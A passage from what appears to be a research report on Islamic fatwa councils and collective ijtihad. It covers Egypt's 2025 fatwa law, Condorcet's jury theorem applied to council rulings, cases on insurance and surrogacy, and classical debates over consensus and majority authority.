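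The speaker of parliament then intervened to satisfy Al-Azhar. According to Al Manassa's *A quiet showdown over fatwa authority* (2025), the full house accepted every amendment that the Grand Imam's deputy proposed. The table compares the final law with the draft described in SceneNow's *Council of Ministers Approves Draft Law to Regulate Fatwa Issuance*.

| | Government's draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
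| Public fatwas | Council of Senior Scholars, Dar al-Ifta | Council of Senior Scholars, Azhar Academy, Dar al-Ifta |
| Private fatwas | The same bodies, the Azhar Academy, the ministry's fatwa committees | The three bodies above, Al-Azhar's Global Fatwa Center, joint committees, qualified ministry imams |
| Ministry's committees | The minister forms them | Al-Azhar, the ministry and Dar al-Ifta supply members, and Al-Azhar's representative presides |

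The Council of Senior Scholars also certifies fatwa training, sets licence terms and may suspend licences. Al-Azhar won the right to form the committee that would write the detailed regulations. Sisi signed the bill as Law 86 of 2025, MENA reported on 10 June in *Sisi signs law regulating Islamic fatwas* (2025).

Under Article 8, people who issue fatwas without authorisation, and media outlets that publish them, face up to six months in prison, a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 Egyptian pounds (about $1,000 to $2,000), or both. The head of the Journalists Syndicate asked parliament to remove the prison sentence, because the constitution forbids imprisonment for publishing offences. Amira El-Adly, a member of parliament, proposed the same change and asked whether the law would treat a citizen with more than 5,000 followers as a media outlet.

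*Parliament backs Al-Azhar's fatwa bill changes, rejects journalists' demands* (Essam Eddin, 2025) reports the government's reply, given by Mahmoud Fawzy, the minister for parliamentary affairs. He said that the penalty would apply only to fatwas that incite violence or discrimination or that defame people, and not to publishing. This is difficult to reconcile with the penalty article, which covers media outlets. If Fawzy is right, the article also adds little, because he says Egypt's media law already allows prison for incitement.

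Egypt's law is stricter than the Saudi order in that it requires authorisation even for private fatwas, while a Saudi scholar without official approval may answer a private question. Public dissent is also riskier, since anyone who today declared bank interest forbidden, as the Salafist Call did in 2015, would seem to fall under Article 8.

### The case for state backing

Supporters of these measures argue that unregulated fatwas confuse and sometimes endanger the public. Sabry complains that practically anyone can now appoint himself a mufti, and that muftis on live programmes take only minutes to answer questions that need research. Defending Egypt's law in The Egyptian Gazette, the head of Dar al-Ifta writes that self-appointed preachers, influencers and political opportunists have turned fatwas into weapons and in many cases incited violence. One supporter of the Saudi order told Arab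 News (*Fatwas only by senior scholars*, 2010) that religious channels host speakers from many schools of thought, whose beliefs viewers may mistake for the truth.

The argument has some force because the older safeguard, a reputation earned over a lifetime, has weakened. People who watch a stranger on television or follow him online cannot know his record, and few can check his proofs. A licence at least shows them that somebody competent has examined the mufti.

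Licensing does not guarantee that muftis will be moderate or that examiners will be fair. Al-Luhaydan was among the most senior scholars in Saudi Arabia, and his training did not prevent his fatwa about television owners. Al-Azhar excluded Usama al-Azhari over his degree while it was competing with the government's religious officials. In such a contest, it is hard to tell whether an institution is protecting the public or itself.

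Supporters can also point to GISBH. If the Perlis committee was right that the group exploited children and families, a warning from the state's scholars may have helped people leave, though a state can prosecute exploitation without ruling on anyone's theology.

### The case against it

Critics object that a council with state power is likely to serve the state. In Saudi Arabia the king chooses the scholars, and in Selangor the sultan can order a fatwa and decide whether it becomes law. Sabry wants collective ijtihad to bring order to fatwas, but his chapter on its problems begins with scholars' lack of independence.

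They also object that official fatwas silence other Muslims. The Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group whose criticisms Coptic Solidarity (2025) published in English, warned that the 2025 law would shut out independent scholars, minorities and reformers. It expected official scholars to obstruct progress on women's equality and on ending female genital mutilation. In parliament, Atef Maghawry of the left-wing Tagammu party worried that Article 8 might prevent independent reasoning. Badrawi (2025) argues in *Fatwa, the Constitution, and the Civil State* that the constitution and the law, not fatwas, hold supreme authority in Egypt.

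The Saudi restrictions had similar effects on reformers. From September 2017 the authorities detained several intellectuals who had called for religious and political reform, including the activist Mustafa al-Hasan, whom they released the following March. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) suggests that the government saw moderate religious voices as a threat to the monopoly it had secured with the 2010 order.

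These restrictions fit badly with the theory of collective ijtihad, whose rulings are only probable. *Fiqh Councils and Their Role in Achieving the Objectives of Collective Ijtihad* (Ouedraogo and Wan Chik, 2025) calls for Malaysia's fatwa authorities to practise it more systematically. But it also says that a group's ruling does not bind other scholars, whereas ijma', the agreement of all the scholars of an age, does. Selangor's enactment gives a single state committee a binding power that the paper reserves for ijma'.

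### Al-Ghazali's hope

The Saudi government dismissed a member of the Council for disagreeing in public but took no action against al-Barrak, who held no office and whose views were far more extreme. This mostly contradicts Muhammad al-Ghazali's hope in 1983 that rulers would find a gathering of scholars harder to silence than a single scholar. It is closer to Yusuf's view that defined bodies are easier to control. But few individuals had al-Barrak's standing, and less prominent scholars lost their websites and programmes.

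The Egyptian case supports al-Ghazali more strongly. In 2017, after Sisi called for limits on divorcing a wife by spoken words alone, the Council of Senior Scholars unanimously ruled that such divorces are valid. iNFOnews called the ruling a rare instance of a public institution contradicting the president. The scholars had some protection because the constitution gives the Grand Imam security of tenure. A member of parliament later proposed letting two-thirds of the council dismiss him, but the proposal failed. In 2025 Al-Azhar again prevailed over the government when the fatwa bill was changed.

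Al-Azhar's scholars used their independence to defend a husband's traditional right, and they now control the licences of muftis who might disagree with them. A council can therefore have more freedom than an individual scholar and also restrict the freedom of other scholars.

Al-Ghazali also had in mind jurists from many countries, whom no single government could control. The official councils in Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Egypt are national. The Jeddah Academy is closer to what he described, but its member states appoint the jurists.

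## Are councils more reliable than single jurists?

Muhammad al-Ghazali thought rulers would find a council harder to silence than a single scholar. Most advocates of collective ijtihad also claim that councils make fewer mistakes. The two claims are separate, since a council could depend on the state and still answer most questions correctly.

### Why a group might err less

Sabry expects council members to notice points that their colleagues have missed or forgotten. He argues that modern education has divided knowledge into so many specialities that no jurist can master the medicine or finance he has to rule on, so jurists need to work with experts. He also blames muftis who work alone for extremely lenient or extremely strict fatwas. In a council, a member with an eccentric view has to persuade his colleagues before it becomes a ruling.

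Sabry claims only that collective ijtihad is "expected to be less prone to error". He argues from what discussion ought to achieve and does not compare how often councils and individual muftis have been wrong.

Two Malaysian legal scholars, Shamsuddin and Ismail (2018), argue in *Pendekatan Ijtihad Jama‘i dalam Pengharmonisasian Ikhtilaf Fuqaha* that bringing jurists' differing opinions together produces sounder ideas, and that discussion eventually leads jurists to the same view or nearly the same one. But a group can converge on a mistake. Shamsuddin and Ismail's account of why jurists disagree helps to show where discussion is useful. Some disagreements come from differences in knowledge and ability, and here a council has a clear advantage, because a member who does not know a hadith can learn it from one who does. Others come from ambiguous texts, and a council of twenty has the same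 words to interpret as a single mufti. Still others come from differences of time and place, as when al-Shafi'i replaced his old opinions with new ones. Two jurists who rule differently for different societies may both be right, so a council that makes them agree may introduce an error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgment. The application of his theorem to fiqh councils here is this report's own, not taken from Sabry or any other writer on collective ijtihad.

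Suppose three jurists vote on whether a contract is lawful, each is right 70 percent of the time, and none influences the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1 percent, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, more often than any single member.

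Larger groups do better still, but only under certain conditions. The table gives results for 21 jurists, about the size of the Makkah Council.

| How the 21 jurists vote | Each is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 83% |
| Independently | 40% | 17% |
| Seven vote as a bloc, the rest independently | 60% | 65% |
| All copy one senior member | 60% | 60% |

Condorcet assumed that members vote independently, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that one of two possible answers is correct. Any of these assumptions may be false for a fiqh council.

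### Independence

A rule in Islamic legal theory would help. According to Sabry, the theorists agreed that a mujtahid who has reached his own ruling may not abandon it to imitate someone else. Muhammad al-Shaybani, Abu Hanifa's student, allowed a mujtahid to follow a more learned colleague.

Classical scholars also relied on independence when judging hadith. They treated a report as certain when so many people had transmitted it, in places so far apart, that the transmitters could not have agreed on a falsehood. Some defenders of majority opinion reasoned that a majority of jurists deserves extra weight, just as a majority of transmitters does. Their opponents replied that passing on a report is different from working out a ruling. The theorem supports the defenders only if jurists reach their views as independently as the transmitters did, and council members do not, because they read the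 same papers and sit in the same room.

The Jeddah Academy commissions a group of jurists and specialists to write papers on a question, and members receive the papers a month before the session. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Test-Tube Babies (In-Vitro Fertilization)* (1985) records that in December 1985 the council discussed scholars' and physicians' studies of in vitro fertilisation. Sabry reports that the council then postponed its ruling and asked its chairman to write a thorough study, which members were to receive at least three months before the next session. This gave members time to look for mistakes in the study, but it also meant that they would all begin with the chairman's view.

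A fairly small bloc can remove most of a council's advantage over a single jurist. If seven of the 21 jurists always vote together, that advantage shrinks from 23 percentage points to five. If eleven do, they decide every vote. The Azhar Academy, whose council normally votes aloud, reversed its position on interest in 2002 and adopted the view its chairman had held since 1989.

Council members can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same experts. The jurists who ruled on brain death in 1986 relied on the same doctors' assurances. Suppose a medical briefing is right 80 percent of the time, and a wrong briefing makes most members vote the wrong way. A very large council will then be right about 80 percent of the time, however able its jurists are.

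Members still have reason to talk to each other, because the benefits Sabry describes come entirely from discussion. Discussion adds information but makes their judgments less independent. A council could get some of the benefits of both discussion and independence if members wrote down their views before the debate and voted secretly after it.

### Competence

Nobody knows whether the average member of an academy is right more than half the time about a new question. It probably depends on the subject. A jurist who has spent his life studying contracts is likely to be right about a type of contract that earlier jurists analysed, but we can infer little from that about how well he will judge a question about ventilators.

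The Makkah Council's rules call for two specialists in Qur'anic studies, two in hadith, two in Islamic jurisprudence and fourteen more scholars of fiqh. Two members must know Islamic history well and another two must know English. The rules reserve no seat for a physician or an economist. Outside experts can make up for this. Ghaly describes, for example, how scientists convinced al-Ashqar that he was wrong about testicle transplants. Sabry still counts the small pool of experts among the weaknesses of collective ijtihad, along with political appointments and the absence of women from the academies. The absence of women could affect the accuracy as well as the fairness of rulings on pregnancy.

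If most members share a false assumption, adding members makes the result worse. That is why a single jurist would be a better choice than the council in the second row of the table, where each member is right 40 percent of the time but the majority is right only 17 percent.

### Whether there is a right answer

Jurists disagree about Condorcet's last condition. Shamsuddin and Ismail write that a jurist may or may not arrive at God's ruling, which implies that the ruling exists before he starts looking. The hadith that a judge who is right earns a double reward fits this view. Other theorists, including the medieval theologian al-Ghazali, held that every qualified mujtahid is right on questions that no definitive text settles, because God has fixed no single answer to them.

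On that second view it makes no sense to call a jurist right 70 percent of the time, so the theorem does not apply to his ruling. It can still apply to the factual questions behind the ruling, such as whether a transplanted testicle produces the donor's sperm, because these have one correct answer under any legal theory. Councils may therefore have a stronger claim to reliability on facts than on law.

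Even if there is a right answer, a council can pass a ruling when most of its members reject each of the reasons for it. The European Council gave two grounds for its ruling on mortgages, necessity and a Hanafi opinion about non-Muslim territory. Suppose that, of thirty members, ten accept only necessity, ten accept only the Hanafi opinion and ten accept neither. Each ground would lose a vote by 20 to 10, yet 20 members would vote to permit the mortgages. This can happen in any council that votes on a conclusion with more than one ground.

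### The ban on commercial insurance

At its first session, the Makkah Council voted to prohibit commercial insurance, in which a company compensates customers for losses in return for fixed premiums. Sabry dates the session to 1977. That would put it in the last days of the year, since the Muslim World League's *Islamic Fiqh Council* gives 22 December 1977 as the Council's founding date. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia gives 1979 for what appears to be the same resolution.

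The mufti's office says that conventional insurance involves riba, gambling and *gharar* (uncertainty about what each side will receive). A driver who pays 400 dinars a year may receive nothing, or 10,000 after an accident, and neither he nor the company knows the outcome when they sign.

Only half the Council's members attended. One of them found no credible objection to commercial insurance and argued that all the members, or at least most of them, should be present for such a serious resolution. He also wanted the Council to consult other scholars in the Muslim world. The Council attached his comments to its resolution. Sabry does not name this member, who took the same position as the Syrian jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa, the leading defender of commercial insurance.

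The theorem gives a rough idea of how much the absences mattered. If each jurist is right 60 percent of the time, cutting the number of voters from 21 to 11 lowers the majority's accuracy from 83 to 75 percent. This estimate assumes that the absent members would have voted much like those present. If they would have voted differently, the result could have changed, because six members are enough to pass a resolution in a meeting of ten.

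Abu Melih thinks the academies' bans on insurance carry special weight because the academies had heard all the arguments for permission, either from the men who made them or from their papers. He scorns accountants who come across one of these arguments and suppose that the academies overlooked it. The Makkah Council answers fourteen such arguments in the text he reproduces from its resolution. For example, defenders of insurance had compared an insurer to a guard, who also sells security. The Council replied that an employer pays a guard for his work, and that security is only the result. Otherwise the guard would lose his wage whenever something was stolen.

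The Council's replies to fourteen objections are good evidence for Sabry's view that councils are thorough, since a mufti on a live television programme would be unlikely to answer so many. But about half the replies rest on one distinction, between help given out of generosity and an exchange for profit. The Council used it to reject comparisons with pensions, binding promises and kinsmen sharing the compensation owed when a relative kills someone by accident. A reader who does not think that profit makes the uncertainty unacceptable will reject all of these replies.

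Other councils reached the same conclusion. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Insurance and Reinsurance* (1985) records that the Jeddah council condemned commercial insurance contracts with fixed premiums that December, after considering the resolutions of other academies. Malaysia's national fatwa council also prohibits conventional insurance. If three councils are each right 70 percent of the time and independently reach the same answer, that answer has about a 93 percent chance of being correct, provided that both possible answers seemed equally likely at the start. If the second and third councils simply follow the first, the chance is still 70 percent. The actual figure is probably somewhere in between, since the Jeddah jurists read other academies' resolutions but also held their own debate.

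Sabry lists poor contact between the academies among their weaknesses. Better contact would save them work and might prevent contradictory rulings, but it would also make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

### Surrogacy within a polygamous marriage

The Makkah Council's reversal on surrogacy is a clearer example of a council correcting its own error. The Council first considered in vitro fertilisation in 1982 but postponed a decision because doctors and scientists had raised doubts about the procedures and members wanted more research.

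In 1984 the Council returned to the question with a thorough study by al-Zarqa and other material. It allowed doctors to fertilise a wife's egg with her husband's sperm and place it in her own womb, and forbade the use of eggs, sperm or wombs from outside the marriage. The difficult case was a man with two wives, one of whom has had a hysterectomy. Doctors would fertilise her egg and the second wife would carry the child. The Council permitted this if it was necessary, if the second wife volunteered and if the doctors took precautions against confusing the couple's eggs and sperm with anyone else's. Some members noted their disagreement beside their signatures because they considered the arrangement a form of surrogacy.

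The Council withdrew the permission at its next session, in January 1985. The fatwa website IslamQA has a translation of the new decision. Members had pointed out that the second wife might also conceive with her husband around the time of the implantation, and could then give birth to twins without knowing which was hers. If one embryo died early in the pregnancy, nobody would know whose child had survived. Gynaecologists and obstetricians at the session confirmed that this could happen.

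This gives advocates of councils some support, because members raised the problem themselves, specialists checked it, and the Council openly retracted its ruling about a year after issuing it. The oversight was still serious. The Council had considered laboratory mix-ups but missed the possibility that a married woman might conceive naturally. Two sessions and a detailed study did not prevent the mistake, though consulting obstetricians before the first ruling probably would have.

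The reversal also does not prove that the second ruling was right. The objection that persuaded the Council in 1985 is weaker today, because the husband and his second wife could avoid intercourse around the time of the implantation, and a genetic test can now identify a child's mother. When the Jeddah Academy banned the same arrangement in October 1986, it gave wider reasons, including that the child would not grow up with his real mother, which a genetic test does not answer. *Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2015), a chapter in a book on Islamic bioethics, states simply that Islam does not accept surrogacy, so the later view has become the standard one.

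Individual jurists correct themselves too, as al-Ashqar and al-Shafi'i did. Councils may have an advantage because other members can raise an objection that the jurist who drafted a ruling would prefer not to consider. But a single jurist can change his mind without waiting a year for the next session.

### Al-Jassas on majorities

Abu Bakr al-Jassas (d. 980), a Hanafi jurist, rejected the idea that a majority could establish consensus. He argued that the majority is sometimes wrong and the minority right, so sound reasoning should count for more than numbers. Opponents of majority opinion had a famous example in Abu Bakr, the first caliph. When some tribes refused to pay *zakat*, the alms tax, after the Prophet's death, he insisted on fighting them although most of the Companions at first disagreed. A vote then would have gone against the position the Companions later accepted.

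They also cited Ibn Abbas, who disagreed with most of the Companions on several questions. His colleagues let him keep his view on how to divide an estate when the heirs' fixed shares add up to more than the whole, but they rejected his permission for temporary marriage because they knew of clear hadith against it. On this account, the Companions judged each of his opinions by the evidence and did not reject any just because he was alone in holding it.

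A calculation supports al-Jassas. Suppose one jurist is right 90 percent of the time and two colleagues are each right 60 percent of the time. If all three have equal votes, the majority is right only about 79 percent of the time. The most reliable rule would be to follow the best jurist even when both colleagues disagree with him.

A questioner who could identify the most reliable jurist would not need a council, but few people can, and the best judge of a sale may be a poor judge of a medical question. Some classical scholars therefore held that a majority opinion carries authority without amounting to consensus. They reasoned that most jurists are unlikely to have missed or ignored the evidence a lone dissenter relies on. This is reasonable when members have heard the dissenter and had time to answer him, but it applies less well to a session that half the members did not attend.

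The surrogacy case partly supports al-Jassas. The minority of 1984 opposed the permission that the Council soon withdrew, but they objected to surrogacy itself, while the Council changed its mind because of the risk of confusing the children. The minority's notes preserved their reason, which a vote count would have left out. When a council publishes dissents, as the Makkah Council did on insurance, later jurists can judge the argument for themselves.

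### What would settle the question

Researchers could start by counting reversals. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *IIFA Resolutions Ebook 2024* (2024) collects the Jeddah Academy's resolutions, so researchers could search it for rulings that the council later changed. The Makkah Council had adopted 129 resolutions by about 2015. If the one on surrogacy was the only one it withdrew, its reversal rate was below 1 percent. But a low rate could mean that a council rarely errs or that it rarely admits errors. Researchers would also need the rate for individual muftis who ruled on the same subjects over the same period.

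Checking the factual claims behind the rulings would be more informative. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta and a research centre at Al-Azhar both issued fatwas on assisted reproduction in 1980, the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences did so in 1983 and the Makkah Council in 1984. Researchers could list the medical claims each fatwa relies on, add fatwas by individual jurists from the same years, and ask specialists to mark the errors without knowing who wrote each one. Economists could check claims about how deposits work in banking fatwas in the same way.

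To find out whether discussion improves judgment, researchers would need to know what members thought before they met. The Jeddah Academy's published debates show what members said, but by then they had read the same papers. Researchers could instead give the same file on a new question to several panels and to jurists working alone, and record each panel member's answer before and after the discussion. Sabry's argument would gain support if members usually moved towards the view of the colleague with the best evidence, but if they usually moved towards the view of the most senior one, the council's judgment would be little better than that person's.

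Specialists could mark the medical and financial parts of the answers. The researchers would have no agreed answers for the parts that depend on interpreting scripture, so there they could measure only whether separate panels reached the same ruling more often than jurists working alone.

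## What authority does a council's ruling have?

Even if researchers showed that councils make fewer mistakes than single jurists, Muslims would have a reason to listen to councils but not necessarily a duty to obey them. Advocates of collective ijtihad disagree about whether such a duty exists. In Resolution 262 the Jeddah Academy's council claimed supreme status for its rulings, whereas Sabry, who supports the academies, holds that a council's ruling is still a fatwa and binds nobody. Kuran's Turkish master's thesis, *Fıkıh Usûlünde Kolektif (Cemâ'î) İctihad* (2021), found that most earlier writers had favoured collective ijtihad from the outset, and that its binding force still needed proper study.

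### Consensus, strong evidence or fatwa

Some contemporary scholars hold that a council's majority decision is ijma' in the only form ijma' can take. They argue that the classical theorists defined ijma' so strictly that nothing ever met the definition. On their account, what later theorists called the ijma' of the Companions was legislation by the small groups that Abu Bakr and Umar consulted.

Abd al-Wahhab Khallaf read the history the same way but thought that governments could make strict ijma' possible. Each government would set the qualifications for a mujtahid, certify the jurists who met them and collect their opinions when a question arose. If all the certified jurists in the Muslim world agreed, their ruling would bind every Muslim. Khallaf's plan requires unanimity, so it does not support treating an academy's majority ruling as binding.

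Ibrahim al-Nazzam, a ninth-century theologian, and some Shia jurists doubted that ijma' was possible. They thought universal agreement on a legal point as unlikely as everyone choosing the same food at the same moment. They also argued that if jurists agreed because they all knew a conclusive text, that text would have survived and nobody would need their agreement. If the evidence was uncertain, so many jurists would hardly reach one conclusion. Defenders of ijma' replied that people choose food by taste, while strong evidence can lead many scholars to the same conclusion. They added that later generations had no reason to preserve a text once its meaning was settled. The sceptics' argument is harder to answer in the case of modern councils, because they mostly rule on new questions for which no conclusive text exists.

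Other contemporary scholars treat a council's ruling as weightier than one jurist's view but still only probable. Some rank it with tacit ijma', in which several scholars announce a ruling and the rest raise no objection. Others say the ruling becomes certain if jurists in general later accept it, openly or by silence. But silence is poor evidence of agreement today, because a jurist in Cairo who publicly rejects an official ruling may risk prison.

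Sabry himself holds that a select group from one council cannot bind anyone, and that a ruling is binding only if all the jurists of at least a whole region issue it. He still thinks a majority formed by consultation often deserves more weight than an equal number of jurists who hold the same view separately. This claim holds only if discussion corrects more errors than it spreads.

Most theorists regarded ijma' (consensus) as infallible, which makes it hard to apply the term to council majorities, because their rulings have changed and conflicted. The Makkah Council reversed itself on surrogacy, and the Azhar and Jeddah academies hold opposite views on fixed bank returns, so they cannot both be infallible.

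Rashid Rida, one of the first modern jurists to equate collective ijtihad with ijma', gave another reason for obedience. According to Muhammad Qasim Zaman's *Consensus and Religious Authority in Modern Islam* (2006), Rida considered an agreement binding because it saves the community from division, and accepted that the people who reach it may be wrong. An earlier scholar, Malcolm Kerr, thought Rida had never reconciled this view with the infallibility of ijma', but Zaman sees less of a contradiction.

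Rida's reason is most convincing where people need to act together. Muslims who want to begin Ramadan on the same day need a single answer more than the best one. But the academies disagree even on whether all Muslims should start the lunar months together. The Jeddah Academy, the Azhar Academy and Egypt's Dar al-Ifta called for this, while the Makkah Council decided in 1979 that there was no need. Sabry asks which resolution should prevail when academies conflict, but proposes only that a coordinating body try to prevent such conflicts.

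### The classical dispute over majorities

Jurists base the authority of ijma' (consensus) on a hadith in which the Prophet promises that his community will never agree on an error. Ikehata and Kosugi (2021), in *Ijmaʻ in Islamic Law and Islamic Thought*, translate a version in which he adds that Muslims who see the community differing must follow the great majority. Each side in the dispute could therefore cite a different part of the same report. Some scholars doubt this hadith's authenticity and prefer another, in which the Prophet says that two are better than one and three better than two, and tells Muslims to keep to the community.

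The medieval theologian al-Ghazali and most other jurists required every mujtahid to agree. They argued partly from the Arabic word for community, *umma*, which can mean all its members or most of them. If the Prophet meant all of them, a majority may err. If he meant most of them, a unanimous ruling is safe too, because it includes a majority. Only unanimity is therefore certain on both readings.

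Abu al-Husayn al-Khayyat (d. about 912) and Ibn Jarir al-Tabari (d. 923) held that a few dissenters do not prevent consensus (ijma'). Supporters of this view pointed out that Ali and Sa'd ibn Ubada had opposed the choice of Abu Bakr as caliph, yet Muslims say that his caliphate rests on ijma'. They argued that if one or two people could prevent a consensus, there would never be one. Their opponents replied that a caliph does not need ijma', and that everyone eventually accepted Abu Bakr anyway. They also held that the command to follow the majority applies to the fundamentals of faith, not to points of law.

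Both sides cited the example of Ibn Abbas. The other Companions tolerated his view on inheritance but rejected his permission for temporary marriage and for exchanging unequal amounts of the same commodity. If a woman dies leaving 42,000 dinars, a husband and two sisters, the Qur'an gives the husband half (21,000) and the sisters two-thirds (28,000), a total of 49,000. Most Companions reduced every share in proportion, so the husband received 18,000 and the sisters 24,000. Ibn Abbas would have given the husband his full 21,000 and the sisters the remaining 21,000.

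Abu Abd Allah al-Jurjani (d. 1007) and Ibn al-Hajib (d. 1249) reportedly turned the Companions' different responses to dissent into a rule. A dissenter prevents ijma' only if the community allows independent reasoning on the question, as it did on the inheritance but not on temporary marriage. The rule's weakness is that the majority decides whether the dissenter had a right to disagree, so a determined majority could always declare a consensus.

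Even al-Tabari's generous definition of consensus gives a modern council's ruling little support, because it requires the agreement of all but a handful of the mujtahids of an age. The twenty-odd members of the Azhar Academy's council who approved fixed returns in 2002 were a tiny fraction of the world's jurists, many of whom disagreed with them.

Scholars have often used the word ijma' (consensus) loosely. An encyclopedia by Sa'di Abu Jayb lists 4,587 cases, but al-Sa'i objects that many of these are only agreements among the first four caliphs, the people of Medina or most scholars. An eleven-volume study published in Riyadh examined 3,430 reported cases and found that some did not fit the definition of ijma', although respected jurists had vouched for them. A council that calls its majority view a consensus is therefore following common usage, but that does not make the claim valid.

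### Whom a ruling might bind

Sabry's survey of modern opinion separates the jurists who take part in a ruling from the lay people who ask for it.

| | Unanimous ruling | Majority ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Members who voted for it | Binding | Binding, as their own conclusion |
| Members who dissented | – | Disputed |
| Lay people | Binding, according to some researchers | Free to follow either view, though the majority's is preferable |

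A member who votes for a ruling must follow it because he has reached that conclusion himself, but he might later change his mind. Some classical theorists guarded against such changes by recognising ijma' (consensus) only after all the jurists who had agreed were dead. Ali Gomaa, the former Egyptian mufti, considers that condition unnecessary. In Ikehata and Kosugi's account of his view, if one scholar changes his mind, there was never ijma' in the first place. A council vote can hardly be more binding than ijma', so a member seems free to leave the majority if his reasoning changes.

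The hardest case is whether a majority ruling binds the members who dissented from it. Some scholars think it does, others think it does not, and a third group recommends that dissenters follow it, as the view more likely to be right, without obliging them to. The rule that a mujtahid may not imitate others counts against binding them. Two members of the European Council, al-Barazi and Hasan, rejected its mortgage ruling. If they had been bound by it, they would have had to tell Muslims in Denmark and London something they themselves believed to be false. A council could reasonably ask dissenters not to present their own view as the council's, without asking them to abandon it.

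Some researchers argue that a unanimous ruling binds lay people because this serves the public interest. Their distinction between unanimous and majority rulings is difficult to apply, because lay people often cannot tell which kind they have, and so whether they must obey it. The European Council's leaders discourage published dissents, and the Azhar fatwa of 2002 did not include the vote.

Lay people have good reason to give weight to a council's ruling. They cannot judge the proofs themselves, so the number and quality of the jurists who agree are useful evidence, especially when the council publishes its debate. The kidney patient who asks about her brother's organ could reasonably prefer the Azhar Academy's resolution to the opinion of one unknown mufti. But the resolution is only evidence, so she could also follow a jurist she trusts more.

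### Malik and the caliph

A well-known argument against imposing one view on all Muslims comes from the jurist Malik. The caliph al-Mansur (r. 754–775) suggested making Malik's law book, the *Muwatta*, the standard code for every Muslim. Malik declined, replying that the Companions had settled in many lands, where each taught and judged according to his own knowledge and ijtihad. Each place had developed its own practice, he said, and forcing them all to adopt a single view would be unreasonable, if not impossible.

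Malik thought some opinions were better than others, and he had strong grounds for preferring the practice recorded in his book, because his school treats the consensus of the people of Medina as a source of law. His refusal of al-Mansur's proposal suggests that a jurist can be confident in his ruling and still deny that a ruler should make everyone follow it. The proposal resembles what Selangor now does for its own Muslim residents when it gazettes a fatwa.

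Defenders of councils can answer that Malik was rejecting the rule of one man's book, drawn from one city, and that his objection applies less to an academy with members from forty countries. But Sabry partly agrees with Malik. He thinks a Middle Eastern academy should not rule on the problems of Muslims in the West without involving scholars who live there, and he would rather leave such questions to a regional body.

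Ubayd Allah Sindhi (d. 1944), an Indian scholar whom Zaman discusses, gave an example of what can happen when reformers ignore local practice. In the early nineteenth century Sayyid Ahmad founded a small Muslim state on India's north-west frontier, where the Afghans did not let widows remarry. He considered this contrary to Islam and sanctioned forced marriages between Afghan women and his soldiers, which turned the local people against his state. The coercion was wrong in itself, so the case does not show that a milder attempt at uniformity would also have failed, but people may resist outsiders who enforce a norm even when they accept the norm itself.

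An article in Oasis, a journal on Islam, attributes the variety of Sunni interpretation to the belief that nobody inherited the Prophet's authority, so no interpreter since him has been infallible. Scholars tried to limit the resulting disagreements but never ended them. Modern academies have more means of limiting them, and Kuran discusses the criticism that collective ijtihad could close the door to individual reasoning. Khallaf came close to wanting that outcome, since he blamed individual ijtihad for legal chaos and argued that only groups should practise ijtihad. Sabry rejects his proposal and wants both kinds to continue, with councils guiding individuals.

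### Consultation as a source of legitimacy

Most advocates say that councils deserve respect because the Qur'an commends shura (consultation). In 3:159, the verse about consultation after the battle of Uhud, God tells the Prophet to consult his followers and then, once he has decided, to trust in God. This seems to leave the decision to him, though at Uhud he had followed their advice against his own judgment. Neither the verse nor the event establishes that the people consulted can bind anyone else.

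Rida and his teacher Muhammad Abduh (d. 1905) relied on another verse, 4:59, in which believers receive the command to obey God, the Messenger and "those in authority among you". Earlier commentators had identified these people as rulers or as religious scholars. Abduh included both, along with military commanders and other leaders to whom people turn in matters of public interest. According to Zaman, Abduh and Rida then equated this wider group with the people whose agreement makes ijma'. Muslims must obey them when they all agree, provided that:

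- they are Muslims;
- they do not contradict God's commands or the best-attested teachings of the Prophet;
- nobody constrains their discussion or their agreement;
- the matter concerns the public interest and lies within their authority and knowledge.

Rida suggested that the people's elected representatives could fill this role, with smaller groups of members handling particular problems. He wanted a select group of members to settle disagreements by looking for guidance in the Qur'an and the Sunna, rather than by simple majority vote. An academy made up only of jurists who decide by majority, often under government oversight, therefore departs from the theory that many of its defenders invoke.

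Mahmud Shaltut, who headed Al-Azhar when the Academy was founded, also described ijma' as collective ijtihad. He believed that anyone capable of study and reflection had the right to take part, and that the result would change with time, place and circumstances. On his view, councils have a role but no permanent authority, because a later council facing different conditions could rule differently.

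### Who sits on the councils

Strict ijma' counts individual scholars, regardless of school. Ikehata and Kosugi report that modern jurists have increasingly cited agreement among the four Sunni schools, or three of the four, instead. An Egyptian reference work on the law of the four schools, whose first volume appeared in 1939, took this approach, as does the 45-volume legal encyclopedia that Kuwait completed in 2006. A council with members from every school can claim a similar breadth. But counting schools hides disagreement within each one, and it leaves out the Shia unless a council admits them, as the Jeddah Academy does.

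Jordan sought wider agreement through the Amman Message, a statement about what Islam is and who counts as a Muslim. Its sponsors held international conferences and collected signatures from officially recognised religious figures. Prince Ghazi bin Muhammad of Jordan claimed that the result was "a historical, universal and unanimous religious and political consensus". Ikehata and Kosugi think that, if this claim is authentic, the method is new, because earlier consensuses emerged gradually and without planning. The signatures only show who agreed among the people the sponsors chose to ask.

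Governments choose the members of several councils, which Sabry sees as a threat to the councils' credibility. At the request of member states, the founders of one academy changed its statute so that each state would appoint its own member. Some governments that had first declined to join the OIC later insisted on sending a jurist to its academy. States have also removed scholars because of the scholars' political views. Sabry adds that members avoid questions about political freedom, human rights and good government because governments pay for the academies.

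After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq and Saudi Arabia both held conferences of scholars, and official muftis issued fatwas for or against the American-led war according to their governments' policies. Sabry's other example is less convincing. Tunisia's state fatwa office supported President Beji Caid Essebsi's proposal for equal inheritance for men and women. Sabry calls its statement politicised because he considers the Qur'anic shares definitive, so he is objecting to the answer as well as to how the office reached it. The office's dependence on the state is a fair reason for suspicion, but a scholar could reach the same conclusion without pressure.

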